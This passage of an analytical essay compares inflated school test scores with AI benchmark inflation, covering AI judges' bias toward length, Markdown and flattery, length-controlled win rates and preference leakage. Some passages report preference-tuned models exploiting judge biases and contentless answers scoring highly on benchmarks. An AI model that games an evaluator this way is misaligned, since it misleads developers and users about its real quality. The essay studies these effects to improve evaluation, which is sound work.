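| Comparison with NAEP | State gain relative to NAEP gain | Retained share |
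|---|---|---|
| Texas, reading and maths | 2 to 6 times | 17% to 50% |
| Kentucky, maths | about 4 times | about 25% |
| Kentucky, fourth-grade reading | large gain against none | about 0% |
| Jacob's group of states | about 2 times | about 50% |
| New York, eighth-grade maths | about 7 times | about 14% |
| New York, fourth-grade maths | about 3 times | about 33% |

Some of the gain that doesn't show up on NAEP may be real learning that NAEP doesn't cover. *Exploring Data and Methods to Assess and Understand the Performance* (Lee, McIntire and Coladarci, 2004), a separate study of Kentucky and Maine, also found that maths gains between 1992 and 1996 were considerably greater on the state tests than on NAEP. It suggests high stakes as one reason. But both states had changed the format of their tests, which made it harder to put scores from different years on the same scale, and scaling mistakes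 can create gains or hide them.

Real improvement may also take longer to appear than inflation. Kentucky's fourth-graders eventually improved on NAEP reading, from about 212 points in 1994 to 218 in 1998. The state had left more pupils out of the 1998 test, many of them with disabilities, which could have raised the average. Lauress Wise used the excluded pupils' state test scores to estimate how they would have done on NAEP. With those estimates included, the rise was still statistically significant, according to Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*. Six points is roughly a sixth of a standard deviation, far less than the earlier gain on the state test.

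### What was real in Chicago

A comparison with NAEP does not show why state scores rose, because schools and their pupils change in many ways over four years. Chicago offers better evidence, since its stakes changed abruptly in the middle of a long series of scores. Under a policy that began in 1996, pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade. Those who failed went to summer school and retook the test. In autumn 1997, the city held back about 20% of its third-graders. It also put 71 elementary schools on probation for low reading scores and threatened to replace their staff.

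In *High Stakes in Chicago* (Education Next), Jacob used pupils' records from before the policy to predict how later pupils would have scored without it, adjusting for changes in the school population and in earlier achievement. By 2000, actual scores were about 0.3 standard deviations above the prediction in maths and 0.2 in reading. Scores in other Midwestern cities, which had followed the same trend as Chicago's until 1996, stayed roughly flat. This is good evidence that the policy raised scores on the Iowa test.

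Chicago's pupils also took a state test, which had few consequences for anyone after 1996. Their results were catching up with those of other Illinois cities, but in grades 3 and 6 this had begun before the policy and did not speed up afterwards. Only grade 8 showed some acceleration, mainly in reading. Chicago improved about as much on the state test as on the Iowa test over the whole decade, so the gains look real by that comparison. But they look inflated once the earlier trend is taken into account, because the policy seems to have done little to raise state test results beyond it.

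The second comparison is the better test of the policy because it excludes progress that was already under way. Jacob still thinks the data are inconclusive. The state maths test had more problem-solving and less plain calculation than the Iowa test, and some of its reading questions had more than one right answer. Pupils may also have tried harder on the Iowa test once it decided whether they moved up, and less hard on a state test that no longer mattered.

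He therefore looked at which questions pupils had got better at. In maths, correct answers rose by 7.1 percentage points on number concepts and 6.8 on computation, but only 4.3 on problem-solving. Estimation and data interpretation were in between, at about 5.5. The Iowa test gives a lot of weight to number concepts and computation, and both are relatively easy to teach, so their larger gains look like reallocation. In reading, the gains were about five points on every kind of question.

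Guessing explains only a small part of this. The Iowa test had no penalty for wrong answers, yet only 58% of eighth-graders answered every maths question in 1994, compared with nearly 63% in 1998. More guessing alone would have lowered the share of attempted questions that students got right, or left it unchanged, but that share rose too.

Jacob concludes that children had probably become better at some parts of maths, even if the gain did not carry over to other tests. He objects to Koretz's view that better performance on the tested sample is of no interest unless it shows mastery of the whole subject. A child who has learned to add fractions has learned something useful. The objection is fair, but it does not justify the usual reading of the score as a measure of maths as a whole. Much of Chicago's gain may be real if the score is meant to measure computation, but the gain is partly inflated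 if the score is meant to measure the whole subject.

### Inflation in low-scoring schools

Schools with low scores are usually under the most pressure to raise them, so their scores might be the most inflated. Klein and colleagues found signs of this in Texas. The gap between black and white pupils narrowed on TAAS but widened slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 the TAAS gap was about half the size of the NAEP gap. The gap between Hispanic and white pupils followed the same pattern. Teachers in low-performing Texas schools also reported more test preparation than teachers elsewhere.

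Another possible explanation is that TAAS was too easy. Strong pupils may have been near the top already, with little room to improve, while weaker pupils could still catch up. The gap would then have narrowed without any extra inflation in weaker pupils' scores. Lee and colleagues also found smaller gaps on the state tests in Kentucky and Maine than on NAEP. They attribute this mainly to NAEP's questions, which distinguish better between strong and weak pupils.

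The 1991 study had predicted more inflation among low-scoring minority pupils, but its first analysis did not find it. The change in a school's scores on Test C was almost unrelated to its proportion of minority pupils or of pupils on free lunches. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the schools differed little on either measure. Three-quarters of them had minority enrolments of at least 70%, and the district as a whole was poor.

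In Chicago, schools with low or middling scores gained more than the highest-scoring schools. The lowest-scoring schools also improved in problem-solving and data analysis, where the higher-scoring ones made little or no progress. If the weakest schools had only drilled pupils for the test, this would probably have produced the opposite pattern, so their larger gains do not prove that their scores were more inflated.

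### Objections to the audits

In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Richard Phelps (2010) argues that researchers have blamed the wrong cause and that lax security inflates scores, whatever the stakes. His title refers to the above-average scores that the physician John Cannell discovered on commercial tests. Most of those tests had no formal consequences, and schools often gave them year after year with the same questions and little supervision.

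He tested this on Cannell's data, measuring inflation by how far a state's scores stood above the national median after allowing for its performance on NAEP. In an analysis of 20 states, those with a high-stakes test had about 6.5 percentage points less inflation, although the result was not significant at the usual 5% level. Low NAEP performance was the strongest predictor of inflated commercial scores. This adds to the evidence on low-scoring schools, although the data are for whole states.

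These figures do not support Phelps's own explanation either. In the same analysis, test security had no detectable effect, and the estimate was for slightly more inflation where security was tighter, the opposite of what Phelps's explanation predicts. Twenty states are too few to separate four possible causes, and Phelps admits that it was often unclear which of a state's tests the survey answers about security described. The stakes variable also recorded whether a state had any high-stakes test, not whether the inflated test was one.

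Part of the dispute is about what "high stakes" means. In the 1980s, many researchers used the term for any test whose results appeared in the newspapers. Phelps keeps it for tests with consequences set by law, such as the loss of a diploma or a job. By that definition, the district in the 1991 study did not have a high-stakes test. In *Dan Koretz's Big Con* (2017), Phelps quotes Koretz's later statement that pupils there were not held back, and tenured teachers did not lose their jobs, because of low scores. Phelps takes this as proof that the study has been misdescribed for 25 years. But if scores became that inflated when the main pressure was publicity, inflation does not require formal penalties. AI benchmarks also put pressure on developers mainly through publicity.

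In the 1991 district study, the parallel form provided a check for leaked questions, because pupils should have done worse on it if teachers had leaked the official test, unless the teachers had seen both. The Texas comparison had no such check. Texas teachers gave TAAS to their own classes, while outsiders supervised NAEP, and there were documented cases of cheating in the state. The gap between the two tests could therefore include cheating as well as coaching and reallocation. Cheating would also make TAAS overstate what pupils had learned, but it would need a different remedy.

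Phelps also objects that nobody can replicate a study of an unnamed district and unnamed tests, and that the 1991 paper was only ever a conference presentation of preliminary results. Koretz and colleagues say that many districts refused to take part because of the political risk, and that one that had agreed withdrew weeks before the tests, despite the promise of anonymity. Koretz has since explained that even the names of the tests might have identified the district. These reasons are understandable, but outsiders still cannot compare the questions on Tests B and C. The case for inflation would be much weaker without the later studies of named states, which used public results.

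His strongest objection is that two tests from different publishers may cover different topics, and a curriculum can change in four years, so pupils need not do equally well on both. The same objection appears in a Nonpartisan Education Review commentary on a later Texas study that used a commercial test as its audit. The best available evidence on how the two tests overlapped came from an older state test and another grade, and even there the shared standards covered only 61% of the questions.

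The alternate test in the 1991 study best answers this objection, because it covered the same content as Test B. For NAEP, Klein and colleagues reply that a national panel agreed on what it should cover, and ask how different reading and maths in Texas could be from reading and maths elsewhere. Their reply is reasonable for a gap as large as the one in Texas, but less convincing for smaller gaps, because they did not compare the content of the two tests in detail. Different content can make one test harder without affecting gains, but it does affect gains when teaching shifts towards topics that only one test covers.

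Phelps, who has worked in test development, would not count such a shift as inflation. He says most state tests include at least one question on every official standard, so they cover the whole domain rather than sample it. But one question on adding two-digit numbers is still a sample of the possible questions on that skill. If the same kind of question appears every year, teachers can prepare pupils for that kind alone.

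Low effort is a weaker objection to the NAEP studies, because it should lower NAEP scores in every year and leave the gain unchanged. It matters more when the stakes change partway through, as they did in Chicago. The parallel form in the 1991 study addresses this objection directly, but Phelps finds the result suspicious because, if the official test really had stakes, pupils should have tried harder on it. But the stakes were for the schools, and eight-year-olds may have tried equally hard on any test their teachers gave them. Koretz later wrote that the fifth-grade results were more extreme but potentially misleading, which is why the published comparison covers only third grade.

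Phelps points out that NAEP scores in Texas rose more between 1990 and 1998 than in any other state but one, and argues that pooling all grades and subjects would have shown a clear improvement. This supports the view that Texas schools got better, but it does not explain why scores improved several times as much on TAAS as on NAEP.

The other dispute concerns a small study by Klein and colleagues, who gave three additional tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils' scores on TAAS maths and a separate open-ended maths test had a correlation of 0.46. The correlation between school averages on the two tests was only 0.02, although averaging usually makes correlations stronger. Klein and colleagues warned that these schools might not be typical. Lorence's *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited* used data on all eligible pupils in the state and found moderate to high correlations between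 TAAS and another commercial test, both for pupils and for schools. His sample was far larger, so the result from the 20 schools probably does not hold for Texas as a whole. This does not affect the comparison of gains, because scores can be inflated even when two tests are highly correlated, as happened in Kentucky.

### Audit items inside the test

Many of these objections arise because pupils take the audit on a different day, under different supervision and with less reason to try. In 2010, Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed a self-monitoring assessment, which puts the audit inside the high-stakes test. Most of its questions follow the usual patterns. A few audit items test the same subject in ways that break those patterns, and pupils don't know which ones they are. An audit item can do this in four ways:

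- **A neglected topic.** The item covers a standard that the test has left out or rarely used.
- **A neglected part of a familiar topic.** If geometry questions have always used regular polygons, with equal sides and angles, the item uses an irregular one.
- **A different answer format.** The pupil writes an answer instead of choosing one, so eliminating wrong options no longer helps.
- **No shortcut.** The item keeps the skill but removes the detail that a trick depends on, for instance by using a right-angled triangle whose sides are not in a memorised ratio.

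Suppose pupils in school $s$ get a proportion $p_s$ of the regular items right and a proportion $a_s$ of the audit items. The difference is

$$p_s-a_s=d+k_s,$$

where $d$ is how much harder the audit items are for pupils with no special preparation, and $k_s$ is the advantage that preparation for the usual patterns gives on the regular items. If $d$ is the same everywhere, it drops out when one compares two schools. For example, if one school gets 70% of the regular items right and another 60%, but both get 50% of the audit items, the first school's lead of ten points comes from preparation that did not carry over.

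The same pupils answer both kinds of question in the same sitting, so differences in effort and supervision largely disappear. Each school also gets its own result, which NAEP cannot provide. From 2011, the Institute of Education Sciences, the US education department's research arm, funded a project to develop the method. The project's researchers planned to look for predictable patterns in existing tests and then check whether scores had risen most on the questions that followed those patterns. New York's education department let them try new designs.

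*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports the first trials of audit items, on maths tests in three grades where earlier research had found inflation. The items worked as intended in many of these trials. The gap between regular and audit items was related to school poverty and to whether pupils had scored just below the "proficient" mark the year before, as one would expect if teachers concentrate on pupils who are close to passing. The link with poverty also supports the idea that poorer schools have more inflation, without relying on a comparison between two separate tests.

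Several results were also null, and Koretz, Jennings and colleagues call for more research on how to write audit items. Some null results are expected, because comparing schools misses any inflation they all share. If every school drills its pupils equally on the same patterns, $k_s$ is the same everywhere and the schools look alike, however inflated their scores are. To measure the shared inflation, researchers need to know how hard the audit items are for pupils who have not prepared for the test. Researchers in the 1991 study learned this about their alternate test by trying it in other districts.

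## What AI judges reward when only style or facts change

Koretz and Béguin proposed audit items that change one feature of a familiar question and keep the skill it tests. With an AI judge, researchers can instead keep the question, change one feature of the answer, and see how far the score moves. This experiment trains no model, so it cannot show that anyone has coached one. It gives an idea of the test weights $w_i$ in the earlier formula for inflation, and so of which features a model could be coached on, but not of the changes $\Delta p_i$ that training produces.

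### Editing the answers

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024). It started from the Arena-Hard answers of the highest-scoring small model in the study, a version of Llama 3 8B tuned with DPO on UltraFeedback, preference data that Zephyr's developers also used. The model ranked above a version of GPT-4, and Feuer and colleagues attributed this to its long, didactic and blandly polite answers.

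They made four altered versions of its answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote three of them, with instructions to keep every factual claim. The bland version was repetitive and avoided synonyms and unusual words, the concise version was as short as possible, and the sarcastic version had an obnoxious, irritating tone. The researchers made the fourth version themselves by changing one important fact in each answer, for example by turning a condition that always holds into one that never does.

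| Edit | Loss of score | What a 40% win rate would become |
|---|---|---|
| Bland | 8% | 36.8% |
| One wrong fact | 13% | 34.8% |
| Concise | 63% | 14.8% |
| Sarcastic | 96% | 1.6% |

These losses do not measure how heavily the judge weighs tone against accuracy, because the edits differ in size. Sarcasm affects every sentence, while the factual edit changes one claim in what may be a long answer. The baseline's answer may also contain mistakes, in which case an added error might not change the verdict. Most readers would also mark down a rude answer, and since no people graded the edited answers, the experiment cannot show that the judge's weighting differs from theirs.

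The result for concise answers is harder to defend, because the judge's instructions listed conciseness as a quality to assess. Still, compressing an answer as far as possible can remove useful explanation even if it keeps every fact.

To save money, Feuer and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge here instead of GPT-4 Turbo, so the same model rewrote and graded the answers. Judges may favour text from their own model family, so the measured losses from rewriting may be too small. GPT-4o-mini is also poor at spotting errors. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, which contains answer pairs labelled for objective correctness. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the labels 67.6% of the time, against 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A current judge would probably take off more than 13% for a wrong fact, although noticing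 one false sentence in a good answer is a different task from choosing the correct answer from a pair.

### Changing the judge's instructions

In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues left the answers unchanged but had the judge pick the better one on each of five criteria as well as overall. They repeated this with four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and calculated how closely models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores.

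| Criterion | Mean correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations don't establish that the judges grade almost entirely on style. The same judge supplied both the criterion scores and the verdict, and a judge that has picked a winner may also score its style higher. The models also ranged from the tiny OPT-125M to versions of GPT-4, so anything that improves with general ability will correlate strongly with the total. Even correctness reaches 0.881. The near-zero correlation for conciseness is more convincing, because both of these effects should have raised it too.

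Correlations between total scores also hide what happens in single verdicts. A follow-up by Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), measured how much of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts is explained by its own criterion scores. They predicted the verdicts from those scores by regression, with and without squares and products of the scores, and kept the better fit. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that the results ranged from 74% of the variation explained for GPT-4o-mini to only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. So even with the most consistent judge, about a quarter of the variation came from something the criteria did not capture.

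If judges give accuracy too little weight, telling them to put it first should change the scores. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tried this with GPT-4.1 as the judge, using fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. The new instructions told the judge to put the accuracy of claims, code and calculations ahead of helpfulness. GPT-4.1 mini's score went from 53.45 to 52.96, a change well within the margin of error. The verdict (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 26.9% of prompts, compared with 21.2% when the original instructions were rerun.

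This could mean that GPT-4.1 already gave accuracy the most weight, or that it weighted the criteria the same way regardless of the instructions. Yorke compared only one pair of models, and if they differ little in style or accuracy, the new criteria would have had little effect. Still, the result suggests that rewording the instructions is not a reliable way to stop a judge from rewarding style.

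### Length bias and the length-controlled win rate

Researchers have studied length more than any other feature, partly because it is easy to change. Dubois and colleagues ran several models on AlpacaEval 2.0 with an added request for either as much detail as possible or a concise but complete answer. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against its own ordinary answers, but it scored 64.3% when asked for detail and 22.9% when asked to be concise. Claude 2.1's ordinary answers scored 15.7%, 0.1 points behind those of one version of GPT-4. When asked for detail, Claude 2.1 scored 24.4%, well above that version's ordinary score.

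Their correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice on each prompt:

$$P(m\text{ beats }b\text{ on }x)=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

- $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is the general advantage of model $m$ over the baseline $b$.
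- $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1, so that each further increase in length counts for less.
- $\phi_{m,b}$ is how strongly a difference in length sways the verdict for this model.
- $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$ for the baseline, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

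As before, $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Setting the length term to zero in the fitted regression gives the judge's predicted choice between two answers of equal length. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these predictions over all prompts.

Suppose that before tuning, a model's answers are as long as the baseline's, and that on a typical prompt the model term is −0.6 and the prompt term is 0.1. The sum is −0.5, which gives a win rate of 37.8%. Preference tuning then makes the answers one standard deviation longer and changes nothing else. If $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1, the length term is $\tanh(1)=0.76$, so the sum rises to 0.26 and the raw win rate to 56.5%, a gain of almost 19 points. The length-controlled win rate stays at 37.8%. Making the answers another standard deviation longer would raise the raw win rate by only five more points, to 61.4%.

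On the real benchmark, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. One version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places on the leaderboard. Preference-tuned open models fell the most. A DPO-tuned Mistral model from the company Snorkel, with answers about 28% longer than the baseline's, dropped eight places as its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the length bias. Of their results, this comes closest to evidence of coaching, but it compares different developers' models, not one model before and after tuning. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement was not significant at the 5% level.

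The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing prompts, checking whether a model wins more often where its answer is longer than usual. If tuning lengthens every answer by about the same amount, there is little variation to estimate from, and the regression may attribute the effect to the model instead. Very short answers can also exploit the correction. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, its length-controlled score was 12.2%, against a raw score of 3.7%, even with a safeguard against this trick. Controlling for length does not protect a benchmark from manipulation in general. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that answers with no useful content can score highly on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

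### When a longer answer is better

The length-controlled win rate uses a single length coefficient for all of a model's prompts, so it adjusts for useful detail and padding in the same way. An answer about whether two medicines are safe together is better if it also gives the dose at which they stop being safe, while an answer naming the capital of Australia does not need three paragraphs. If tuning has taught a model to include steps it used to skip, the correction removes part of a real improvement.

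Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested which kinds of extra length GPT-4 Turbo rewards. They had the model write variants of its own AlpacaEval answers and judge them against the originals. Answers pasted three times had a win rate below 50%, and answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost clearly. Answers that covered the question more thoroughly beat the originals, and the originals beat concise answers. GPT-4 Turbo apparently rewarded the amount of information in an answer rather than its length.

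This partly justifies the judge's preferences and suggests that some of the 63% loss for concise answers in the editing experiment is due to missing content. But more information is not always more useful. A prompt that asked for richly detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 50% to 70%, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether users would have liked those answers that much more.

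Their alternative to regression is to keep baseline answers of several lengths and compare each new answer with one of similar length. They used this method to examine DPO on the Tülu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. DPO raised the win rate on the length-matched benchmark too, but by less than on the ordinary one, so length seems to account for only part of the judged gain. The rest could still come partly from other features the judge rewards, since the same judge graded both comparisons.

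Developers can learn more from the raw and length-controlled gains together than from either alone. If the two agree, length probably doesn't explain the gain. If only the raw gain is large, someone has to read the answers to find out whether the extra text is useful.

### Do newer judges still prefer length and layout?

The editing and length experiments used judges from 2023 and 2024. Newer evidence on length seems contradictory. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench answers for all 21 judges, including models released in early 2026. For *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) wrote pairs of answers with the same content, so a fair judge should call each pair a tie. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In another 50, one answer had Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists) and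 the other was plain prose. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other one.

Five judges appear in both studies:

| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer answer | Length correlation on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.004 |
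| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.003 |

Llama 3.3 70B has one of the smallest correlations but the strongest preference for longer answers, so a correlation close to zero on MT-Bench does not show that a judge ignores length. The MT-Bench answers differ in many other ways, and Norman and colleagues warn that they used a single set of instructions and switched off the models' built-in reasoning. Their figures are surprisingly uniform, since chance alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.02 with about 2,400 comparisons. Soumik's pairs are the better test of whether length matters when content is equal, although there are few of them. All five judges also preferred a complete answer to a truncated one at least 88% of the time, so they were not choosing by length alone.

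Stronger judges seem harder to sway with empty text. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that adding the same meaningless padding to answers produced a bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for judges from the MiniMax M2 series. The difference matters to anyone using a small open judge to save money.

The preference for Markdown is larger and more consistent. To check whether readers share it, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is wide. Yorke notes that Arena-Hard v2.0 now names Gemini 2.5 as its official judge, together with style control, a regression adjustment like that of Dubois and colleagues that covers formatting as well as length. Developers who report scores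 from such a judge without style control leave the preference for Markdown in the result.

A model could also learn habits other than layout and length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier in jargon. They showed the pairs to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. The judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The judges disagreed most with the human votes on length and vagueness. This is stronger evidence than the 2024 editing experiment because the human votes show where judges' preferences differ from people's.

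Newer judges may also still miss changes in meaning. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. When edits changed the wording or layout but kept the meaning, the judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time. When small edits changed the correct verdict, as human annotators confirmed, the judges changed theirs only 31.9% of the time. This task is narrower than grading chat answers, but the result repeats the pattern of the wrong-fact edit with newer judges and better controls. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) planted a single flaw in long conversations, at matched tone and length, and found that 21 judges varied very widely in how reliably they located and named it.

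Chen and colleagues also found that a simple predictor that saw only surface features, such as length and formatting, matched 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. A judge can therefore agree with many of those votes without understanding the answers, so agreement with them is weaker evidence of good judgement. Among the edits that changed the meaning, all seven judges were better at noticing those that broadened a claim than those that made it sound more certain. Preference tuning with such judges would do little to discourage a model from sounding more certain than its evidence allows.

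## What happens when the teacher and the judge are related

AI judges share many preferences, but each company's models also have their own habits. A student model can pick up these habits from its teacher, and may then score higher when the teacher also grades it. Researchers call this preference leakage. Measuring it requires varying the teacher and the judge while keeping everything else the same.

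### Measuring preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers then used SFT to train one copy of Mistral-7B and one of Qwen-2.5-14B on each teacher's answers. They started from base models because the chat versions might already have learned from another company's model. This gave three versions of each student that differed only in their teacher. All three judges compared the versions in pairs on the prompts from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

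The preference leakage score for two teachers $i$ and $j$ is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i)-A(i,j)}{A(i,j)}+\frac{W(j,j)-A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right],\qquad A(i,j)=\frac{W(i,i)+W(i,j)}{2}$$

- $W(i,j)$ is the win rate of the student taught by $i$ against the student taught by $j$ when $j$ is the judge.
- $W(i,i)$ is the same student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge.
- $A(i,j)$ is the average of these two win rates.

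Suppose each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. Each student's average win rate is 50%, and its win rate under its own teacher is 10 points higher. Those 10 points are a fifth of the average, so the score is 20%. If there are no ties and the students are evenly matched on average, the score equals the gap between a student's two win rates.

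In one real comparison on AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1%, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%, so the choice of judge decides which student wins. The score for this comparison is 18.4%. The table shows scores averaged over the two benchmarks and includes later tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Teachers, who also judge | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
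|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Because the score does not show which of the two judges is favouring its student, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts. Relative to these people's votes, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least. The size of the scores also depends on the judge's instructions. Rewording them raised the Arena-Hard score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%.

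### Relatedness and size

Further tests used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, whose average score was 23.6%. The score fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and to 2.8% when they were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. This fits the idea that more closely related models have more similar preferences. But the older models are also weaker judges, and picking winners at random would produce a score of zero, so noisier judgments may explain part of the drop.

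Leakage can also pass through an intermediate model. Li and colleagues trained fresh copies of Mistral on answers written by the trained Mistral students. The leakage score was still 19.3%, or 22.3% when the prompts were new. A developer who has never used GPT-4o directly may therefore still benefit from having it as judge, if the training data came from a model that learned from GPT-4o. Mixing the teacher's text with human-written answers or text from other models reduced leakage roughly in proportion, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

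Smaller students generally showed more leakage. In the Llama 3 family, the average score was 26.8% with one billion parameters, 24.5% with three billion and 23.4% with eight billion. In the Qwen-3 family, it fell from 31.8% at 0.6 billion to 25.6% at 14 billion. The pattern is only rough, since Qwen-2.5-3B had the highest score of all, 35.4%, above the Qwen-2.5 versions with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

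Li and colleagues suggest that small models may be able to learn only surface features that recur constantly, such as format, while larger ones also learn more of the content. They did not test this conjecture. The differences are also modest, given that rewording the judges' instructions moved the average for Mistral by about four points.

### Learning from a teacher's text or from its preferences

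The students described so far learned by imitating their teacher's text. Li and colleagues found much less leakage with preference tuning, in which students learn from the teacher's choices between answers. They first trained Mistral on human-written answers. Each teacher then chose between two answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and the researchers used DPO to train a separate student on each teacher's choices.

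| How the student learned from its teacher | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| DPO on the teacher's preferences | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Four of the teacher's answers in the prompt, no training | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

For evenly matched students, a score of 5.2% means that a student wins about 52.6% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 47.4% when the other teacher is. Li and colleagues link the low figure to earlier evidence that training on pairs leads to less memorisation than SFT. A simpler reason to expect a low figure is that SFT trains the student on every word of its teacher's answers, whereas a preference only shows which of two existing answers is better. Wherever GPT-4o and Gemini chose the same answer from a pair, their students received identical training, so leakage could come only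 from the pairs on which the teachers disagreed.

If this result holds for other models, it is good news for preference tuning, because little of the judged gain would depend on having the teacher as judge. It doesn't follow that only about 5% of the gain is inflated. The experiment compares two tuned students with each other, not one student before and after tuning, so it does not measure a gain at all. The score also misses any taste that the two judges share. To see why, write the win rate of student $i$ against student $j$ under judge $k$ as

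$$W(i,k)=\tfrac12+(q_i-q_j)+(s_i-s_j)+(u_{k,i}-u_{k,j}),$$

where $q$ is the real quality of a student's answers, $s$ is the extra credit that every judge gives them, and $u_k$ is the extra credit that only judge $k$ gives. Subtracting the win rate under one judge from the win rate under the other leaves

$$W(i,i)-W(i,j)=(u_{i,i}-u_{i,j})-(u_{j,i}-u_{j,j}).$$

Both $q$ and $s$ have dropped out. Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini both overrate long answers with many headings, and DPO teaches both students to write them. Each student might gain 15 points against a fixed baseline under either judge, 12 of them from length and layout. Against each other, each student would still win half the time, and the leakage score would be zero. The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may mean that neither judge favours any student, or that the two have very similar preferences.

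Shared tastes are a realistic worry because judges from several companies prefer Markdown more than people do. Judges also make many of the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, with $n=10$ and $\rho=0.21$, the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Errors were even more correlated among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. Yang and colleagues also found that mixing judges from different families is not enough to make their errors independent.

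Shared mistakes can favour small students in particular. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when judges marked other models' answers without an answer key, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it passed wrong answers that matched its own.

DPO can also greatly amplify a small difference in style. For *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B to prefer answers with three bold section headings over answers with two. DPO raised the number of such sections per answer from 5.9 to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. SFT on the three-section answers lowered the number to 4.4. The researchers built these pairs to differ in the number of headings, and real preference data is much more mixed. But if all judges slightly prefer headings, DPO could make every student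 overuse them without raising the leakage score.

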